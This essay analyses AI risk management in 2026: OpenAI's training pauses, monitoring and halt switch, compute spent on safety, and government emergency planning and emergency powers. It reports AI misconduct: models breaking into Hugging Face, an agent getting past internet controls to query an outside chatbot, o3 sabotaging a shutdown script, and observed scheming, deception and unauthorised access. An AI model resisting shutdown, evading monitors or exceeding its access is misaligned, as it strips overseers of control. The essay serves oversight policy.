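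OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible. The company's framework required safeguards mostly before release, and during development only for models at the Critical threshold, so it offered little protection in this case. Google's framework has a similar gap. For models that could automate AI research or pursue goals of their own, it requires limits on their behaviour before release and before high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

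OpenAI's tests had also missed problems with another model built to work on a task for a long time. OpenAI explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that a limited number of staff had been using the model when they saw new kinds of failure. It paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the remaining projects one by one, giving priority to safety research, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

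That document, published on 18 August, also disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour.

OpenAI had another reason for caution. On 7 August it had decided that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

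In August OpenAI also set a rule that if its monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work.

The next serious alarm came on 20 September. During a training exercise that involved searching for information, an AI agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the controls on its internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the work did not stop for two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, staff missed it by a wide margin.

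OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October. During the pause it investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. The pause was long for a breach in which the agent only asked a chatbot for help and seems to have done no serious damage. But the agent had got past controls that OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening, and the company couldn't know whether the next one to get out would do more harm.

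On 18 November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and the company keeps testing this isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher has written. For frontier models, output also stops if the Control Room fails.

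The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. The time people take to decide counts too, as it does for an army brigade, and a faster switch will save little time if staff again wait two hours before using it. OpenAI could shorten the wait by letting the monitoring system stop the work and asking people to approve the restart. It now does this when a model reaches the internet, which is a sensible place to start because frontier training should never involve an internet connection.

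A new requirement for written evidence may matter more than the switch. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases that rigorous. Still, under the requirement, researchers who want to continue a run have to explain why it is safe, whereas before the burden lay mostly on whoever wanted to stop it.

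OpenAI now also has a clearer procedure for easing precautions. It keeps a new model isolated during research. The model has to pass a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. It has to pass another before the public can use it. At each stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour. The procedure's weak point is that the reviews depend on tests, and in July the tests missed the problems that staff found by using the model.

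### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has published very little about the price of these steps. The sizes below are rough judgements.

| Step | Price that OpenAI has disclosed | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Pause staff access to one model | None | Small, because few people were using it |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | None | Large |
| Rebuild research systems with stronger isolation | "Great cost and delays" | Large, but later models benefit too |
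| Monitor training runs and tests that use tools | About 20% of the computing monitored | Large, and it continues |
| Stop training and evaluation for eleven days | An unspecified competitive cost | Large |
| Central halt switch | None | Probably small |

The 20% means that for every 100 units of computing that models use while OpenAI monitors them, the monitoring uses about 20 more. If the monitored work accounted for half of the company's computing, the total would rise by about 10%. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Customers may still have to wait longer for releases.

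Suppose a company spends $20bn a year on computing for research, and a pause leaves half of it idle for eleven days. The pause wastes about $300m. To justify that, it would have to reduce the probability of the $1,000bn cyberattack by at least 0.03 percentage points, for instance from 3% to 2.97%. A pause in which engineers repair a known gap could plausibly do that. The real cost might be lower, because researchers can use idle machines for other work, or much higher if a competitor takes the lead.

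OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems while projects waited. It could probably have avoided some of this disruption by isolating the systems before its models became so capable. The same engineering disrupts much less work when it is part of a planned upgrade than when a halted laboratory can't restart until it is finished.

### How much computing should go to safety?

Companies can also use computing power for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, spread over four years. It disbanded the team responsible the following May, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the team had never received close to that amount. In 2024 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI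 companies do not publish the share they spend on this work.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially uses 50% of its computing to develop more capable models, 5% to make them safer and 45% to serve customers. The 5% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement at a real company. Over 18 months, the company's AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and people may permanently lose control of it during that time.

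In the model, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received, or about two months' worth, so that the company can do more safety research. If the value of the service grows with the square root of the computing behind it, this is roughly what customers would lose if safety research's share of computing rose from 5% to 15% and the increase came entirely from their share. The extra research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower.

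Both reductions remove nearly half of the underlying danger. The same effect would cut a starting risk of 3% to about 1.6%. Giving up two months of service would then be worthwhile if losing control of AI would take away more than about twelve years of it, as a permanent loss surely would. If safety research were only a tenth as effective, the threshold would be over a century. Tripling safety's share can therefore be justified without a high probability of disaster, but only if the research works, and Gan had to assume how well it works.

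Gan finds that safety research should get a larger share of computing, relative to serving customers, at the beginning than at the end, because what researchers learn early makes every later model safer. A company that waits until its models are dangerous will have less time to use what it learns.

Instead of taking the extra computing from customers, the company could take it from the development of more capable models, which would delay those models. The delay is smaller when development already uses most of the computing. If progress depends on the square root of computing, as Gan assumes, cutting development's share from 50% to 40% slows progress by about 11%, while cutting it from 73% to 63% slows progress by about 7%. Gan finds that development becomes a better source than customers when its share exceeds roughly 64%. In one leading laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing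 costs are for uses other than serving paying customers.

A company could fix in advance the share of its resources that goes to safety research, which would be easier to check than a promise to do enough. Gan finds that this has little downside even if nobody yet knows how productive the research will be, unless the research also makes models more capable. That exception matters because some safety research does, and outsiders struggle to tell which. A company could also meet a 20% target by relabelling some of its ordinary work.

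### Competition

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise because a careful company that paused alone might leave the least careful ones to set the pace of AI development, and might also lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI thinks being honest about this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would break under pressure, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

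One of Anthropic's remaining promises is that if it is clearly ahead and has a model that can automate AI research, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But the promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress could end the delay even if the model is as dangerous as before.

When Google decides whether to release a model that someone could misuse, it also considers whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. If they are, its release adds little risk. This reasoning is correct for one company, but it can go wrong when several use it. Suppose three companies have models that could help a novice make a weapon. Once the first company releases its model, the second can argue that its own release adds little risk, and the third can argue the same with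 even more confidence. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and its trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on such an argument.

The argument is also much better for some precautions than for others. A filter on one company's model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another company, so e in the break-even formula is close to zero. But a company that isolates its training runs makes them safer whether or not anyone else does the same. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because of weaknesses at OpenAI, which the company would have had reason to fix however careless its competitors were.

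In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page report on its risks. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed cases of models getting into real organisations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, although both had signed a joint letter about pacing the development of frontier AI.

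OpenAI has since proposed, in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), that companies agree on common limits. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models exceeded an agreed level of ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the level or how a company would pass, and companies would find these details the hardest to agree on. If they did agree, a laboratory that paused would lose much less, because its competitors would face the same check.

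### Planning for the aftermath

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI disaster. According to Tech Times UK's summary of the story, *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026), some insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, such as a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or essential utilities. Other scenarios involved a swarm of AI agents escaping during a test, or criminals finding an unexpected use for a public model.

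OpenAI replied that its teams practise for a range of scenarios and regard none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The forecast came from unnamed sources and included no probability, so it is weak evidence that a disaster is close. It is better evidence that people inside the companies take the danger seriously enough to spend time on it.

Much of the planning that Axios described concerns how to influence the restrictions that would follow a disaster, and Congress already has bills that would give the government a say over releases. This planning may be prudent for the companies, but it wouldn't help a hospital that had lost power. An exercise prepares people for the disaster itself if it produces a list of models to switch off, names someone with the authority to do so at night, and collects the phone numbers of the utilities and banks that would need help. Once a company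 has gathered its executives for an exercise, this extra work could be done in an afternoon.

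## How governments prepare for AI emergencies, and why they misjudge the scale

A company can switch off its own model, but governments have to keep hospitals running and tell the public what to do while the company's engineers work out what went wrong. Officials need early signs of trouble, reports from the companies involved, a way to rank incidents by severity, someone with the authority to act, responses they have practised and a plan for recovery. By December 2026 China, the European Union, Britain and the United States each had some of these.

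### Early signs

Intelligence services list the things an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as moving fuel and field hospitals forward, and then watch for each one. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to obey
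- deceiving people
- manipulating vulnerable users
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring access or other resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from safe behaviour after release

They found evidence of all seven. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials so it could finish its task. Clearer instructions made some models do this less often but didn't stop it completely.

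Some of the evidence is too broad to serve as a warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure computer code as an example of pursuing the wrong goal, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of 7,700 AI-written files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so an official who treated it as a sign of losing control of AI would get false alarms every day.

Legislators have a similar problem with definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that loss of control now appears in several legal texts. In one, a Senate bill from September 2025, the definition begins with an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction. Read loosely, that covers a chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer.

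Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What officials would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere, even in research |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in products |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several products |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, measurable harm, or systems that undermine their own safety controls |
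| 5 | Controls have failed and the harm is on a national scale |

They don't say which level the world has reached, and the scale would make it hard to decide. OpenAI's models escaped during a controlled test in July 2026, which points to level 1, but they also broke into another company's systems, which points to level 4. Unlike the military's graded alerts, the scale has no set action for each level. It also can't return to level 0 unless officials agree to ignore what researchers have seen.

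Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That is a good reason to pay someone to watch for loss of control, but any further measure has to pass the break-even test.

Governments also depend heavily on the developers' own tests. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently during tests, and that anyone can modify an openly available model without supervision. They want governments to agree on what counts as loss of control and to protect employees who report dangers. Protecting these employees costs very little, and they may notice problems that the official tests miss.

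### Incident reports and severity levels

Since January 2026, California has required developers to report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours, and New York's 72-hour rule starts a year later. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to report early.

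Some people will think these rules go too far. A company in the middle of an incident may have to send different forms to several governments, and its first account will often be wrong. If companies report every minor problem to protect themselves, officials may start to pay less attention to the reports. A single short form that every government accepted would solve much of this.

The rules may also be too weak. According to Zhang and colleagues, the largest civil penalty is $1m in California and $3m in New York, where it applies only to repeat offences. Neither is a strong reason for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing to report something embarrassing. The state laws also apply only to large developers, so they don't lead to a report when a criminal misuses a model that anyone can download.

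China has gone furthest in adding AI to its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

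The guidelines aren't binding. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophe. In one survey, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. The rules can also go too far. A developer has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values" to pass the security assessment before release, so the assessment that might catch a dangerous model also restricts what people can read.

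The United States has a severity scale for cyber incidents but no agreed threshold for an AI emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, and suggested borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. A year later, CNAS was still calling for better detection, faster policymaking and a way to manage incidents. It called the Trump administration's AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left open who would have the authority to carry it out.

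### Who decides, and what they have practised

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, also said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before the dedicated British law that a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

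A committee chaired by the prime minister can settle arguments between ministries quickly and costs almost nothing, but it is poorly suited to handling an attack at three in the morning. For that, a government needs a duty officer with written authority to take the first steps, and a deputy in case the officer can't be reached.

Britain also has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which ministers could use in an AI emergency without waiting for an AI law. It lets them make temporary regulations when ordinary laws are too slow, but Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Ministers didn't use the act during the Covid-19 pandemic, preferring powers with fewer limits, so they may not use it in an AI emergency either.

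Officials can practise responding to AI emergencies cheaply, for instance in RAND's simulated meetings of the US National Security Council. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises, which showed that policymakers knew much less than researchers about what losing control of an AI system could involve.

An exercise is useful only if somebody fixes the problems it exposes. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, several months into a real pandemic, the government had fully dealt with eight of them. The few days of role-play cost very little, but the fixes needed money and staff.

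Some international responses don't need a new treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests extending existing arrangements. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could use its crisis procedures if AI caused a market collapse.

### Containing the problem and recovering

The right response depends on whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the example of many AI agents competing for energy or money faster than people can intervene. Nobody intended the competition, and it stops once someone disconnects the agents from each other. The paper recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Governments and companies can build these now with little political opposition.

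A system that resists is much harder to contain. Gruetzemacher proposes starting with closer monitoring and isolation, then shutting down networks and, as a last resort, the electricity supply. Cutting the power could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Officials would also have to keep the measures in place until they had removed the threat, because the system might have left dormant copies on other machines.

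A rule that a network must stay off until officials prove that no copies of an escaped AI remain could keep it off indefinitely, because such proof may be impossible. Suppose that shutting down the internet across the United States reduced output by a fifth, or about $17bn a day. If the escaped AI might cause a loss of $1,000bn, another day of shutdown would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of that loss by at least 1.7 percentage points. A shutdown could easily meet that threshold on the first day but no longer meet it by the tenth. Officials could then restore hospitals and payments first and watch those networks closely.

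Gruetzemacher also recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, so that a shutdown does less harm. Leaders would then be more willing to order one when it was necessary. They might also be more likely to order one by mistake, but a false alarm would do less damage.

The table shows which parts of an emergency system are cheap and which would also help in other emergencies. The costs are rough judgements.

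| Part | Cost | Useful against other threats? |
|---|---|---|
| List of early signs | Low | Very little |
| Incident reports | Low if there is one short form | Yes, especially ordinary cyberattacks |
| Severity levels with set actions | Very low | Yes, if all emergencies share them |
| Duty officer with written authority | Low | Yes |
| Exercises | Low, but fixing the problems costs more | Yes |
| Automatic circuit breakers | Moderate | Partly |
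| Backup power, offline records, medicine stocks | High | Yes, against almost anything |
| Power to block or withdraw a model | Low to create, possibly very high to use | No |

For recovery, Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that look for causes without punishing anyone, so that the people closest to the failure will be honest about it. Such investigations are also cheap, though a government may have to keep them separate from any prosecution.

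### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

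Critics can fairly say that these powers invite excessive caution. People will blame a regulator that approves a model used in an attack, but hardly anyone will notice the medical research that a six-month delay prevents. The order against Anthropic in June showed that a hurried restriction can also hurt the people defending computer networks. A small company would also find it harder than OpenAI to pay for an approval process.

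Other critics can just as fairly say the proposals do too little. A regulator without binding standards may struggle to justify blocking anything. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, it will be more than 20 times as great by then.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest when a dangerous model would be hard to withdraw, such as when anyone can download the weights. It is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can restrict it later. A law could treat the two kinds of model differently, and it could require the regulator to publish how long each decision took and what users lost because of the delay.

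### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks gave governments a chance to match their response to an existing threat. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software companies were fixing flaws remarkably fast, partly because AI was finding more of them. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used those flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

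Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. So the rise had probably begun before Horne's warning, and officials took weeks to recognise it.

Many attackers were using ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to test a network's security. The FBI said in an alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. Attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX's developer took the original offline in October, but copies kept spreading.

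At that speed, a company's report to a government will usually arrive too late to help the first victim, even if it meets California's 24-hour deadline, but it can still help the next one. The power to block new models would have done little, because attackers were using cheap models that anyone could download.

The most useful finding in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* was that the attackers used no new weaknesses. Ordinary good practice, such as installing updates and removing forgotten passwords and access keys, could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attacks were also noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

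Suppose these attacks cost a country $5bn a year and good practice would stop 90% of the losses. If a campaign persuaded a tenth of the vulnerable organisations to adopt it, and their losses were typical, the country would save $450m a year and also lose less to ordinary criminals. Emergency powers are unlikely to do as well against these attacks.

The British finding is only partly reassuring, because the NCSC could only examine attacks that somebody had noticed, and a quieter attack might use something new. Organisations have also had the same advice for years without following it, and a small hospital with one computer technician may need money or staff more than another warning.

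Attackers' tools may soon improve, too. On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest simulated attack, on a well-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal using the public versions would find such an attack harder. But the test shows what attackers could do if they got round the safeguards or if a similar model became freely available.

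The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which called on organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised them to put fewer systems on the internet and install updates within hours. Fast updates can backfire, as CrowdStrike's did, so an organisation should update a few machines first, even if it updates the rest only an hour later.

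On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that organisations set their systems to automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, and have staff check afterwards. This is a sensible use of a circuit breaker, because one organisation loses a few hours of work if the alarm is false.

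The FBI's warning was about criminals using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, but its title could mislead people about the scale of the threat. The FBI wrote "super intelligence" because an executive order had told agencies to use that term for all AI, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Skinner also notes widespread outages in the preceding weeks, most of which officials attributed to technical faults. A reader who connected the outages with "super intelligence" would have imagined a much worse threat than the one the FBI described.

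Overall, the British response was proportionate. The NCSC told organisations what to do, did not ask for emergency powers, and raised its warning when a test result justified doing so.

### Why governments prepare too little

Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how those counties voted in presidential elections. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though $1 of preparation prevented an estimated $15 or so of later damage. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent roughly $3bn a year on relief and less than $200m on preparation.

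The $15 figure comes from disasters such as storms and floods, which happen often. Preparation for an AI emergency could easily return less, or nothing if the emergency never comes. The finding about voters probably applies to AI too, since an AI attack that never happens is even harder to see than a flood held back by a wall.

Voters may have sensible reasons for behaving this way. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters can see when a flood victim needs help, but often can't tell whether a new flood wall is useful or a favour to a builder. If this is right, lecturing voters about the future won't help much. A government could earn more credit by letting an outside body test its preparations and publish the results.

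Ministers also leave office. If a threat has a 3% chance of occurring within five years, a minister who serves for two of them has only about a 1.2% chance of having to deal with it. But that minister has to find all the money for preparations now, and may have to take it from a school or a hospital.

### Why they overreact and keep the measures

After a disaster the incentives reverse. The public wants action, and officials know the public won't forgive them for missing a second attack. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few members had time to read the long bill properly.

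In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that governments grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back, which he calls a ratchet. The ratchet looks weak in US federal spending, which rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% during the Second World War but had fallen to about 11% by 1948. Wartime powers lasted longer. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to regulate trade with wartime enemies.

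A measure can also last because it works. The American government began deducting income tax from most wages in 1943 to pay for the war, and it kept doing so partly because the system was convenient. Higgs's argument therefore supports checking whether a measure is still worth having more than it supports refusing every new power. Legislators will also have more time to limit an AI law if they write it before a disaster than if they write it in the month after.

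The US government's colour-coded terrorism alert is a clear case of a measure that stayed in place too long. Introduced in March 2002, it had five levels, from green to red, and never went below yellow, the middle one. During an orange alert in 2003, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $70m a week on security. Air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended in 2011.

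The alerts rarely told people what to do, and officials had the same reason as military officers not to lower a level. An outside panel spent about two months reviewing the system in 2009 and found that the public had little confidence in it. In 2011 the department replaced it with alerts that describe a particular threat and have an expiry date.

For more than four years the department issued no alerts under the new system. Then in December 2015 it added bulletins, which describe general trends and usually last a few months. It renewed them so often that one was usually in force from then until late 2023. Because bulletins expired, officials had to write a new justification for each renewal. That was an improvement on leaving the same airport announcement in place for five years, but the temporary warnings still became normal.

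### Do stand-down rules work?

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The PATRIOT Act set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The National Security Agency was secretly using one of the other two to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which a leak revealed in 2013. That provision's next expiry date, in 2015, forced Congress to vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The provision lapsed in 2020.

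Britain's record is similar. Parliament rushed through a Prevention of Terrorism Act in 1974, after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. The law had "Temporary Provisions" in its title and was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. But most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended on schedule two years later. By then vaccines had greatly reduced the danger, and many people were tired of restrictions. An expiry date seems to work best when the threat has visibly faded or the measure is unpopular.

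A scheduled review of emergency powers does little if the person who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them, or if skipping the review has no consequences. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still extending it more than 45 years later. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress mostly ignored this.

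Britain's terrorism threat level is a better model. Analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, rather than ministers, set it, and each level has a published meaning. "Substantial" means that an attack is likely and "severe" that it is highly likely. The analysts lowered the general level in 2019, 2021 and 2022, and raised it again when the threat grew. Britain and America faced different threats, so this isn't a controlled comparison with the American colours. Still, officials probably find it easier to lower a level when it is defined by the chance of an attack and when they don't have to win elections.

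Published criteria for lifting restrictions would be particularly useful when the restrictions apply to AI models. The June order against Anthropic had none. A government could instead say it will lift a restriction once the company has fixed a named flaw and two outside teams have spent two weeks trying to exploit it and failed. The criterion might still be wrong, but people could see whether the company had met it. If the government kept the restriction anyway, it would have to explain why.

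How long a restriction lasts should depend on how quickly the facts can change. A week may be long enough to investigate one flaw. A law that regulates frontier models could reasonably last two years, but its technical thresholds may need review every few months. Very short periods cause problems too, because companies can't plan around rules that may soon expire, and officials who have to justify a measure every week will have less time to check whether it is working.

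Independent inquiries are usually too slow to end a measure, but they can improve the next response. The American commission on the 11 September attacks reported almost three years after them, and Congress then reorganised the intelligence agencies along the lines the commission had recommended. The first report of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry came out in July 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began. It found that the government had planned mainly for influenza, the wrong kind of pandemic. AI companies could replace their models several times in four years. Air accident investigators avoid this delay by publishing preliminary findings, usually within about 30 days, before the full report. An AI inquiry could do the same if it had the right to see the company's records.
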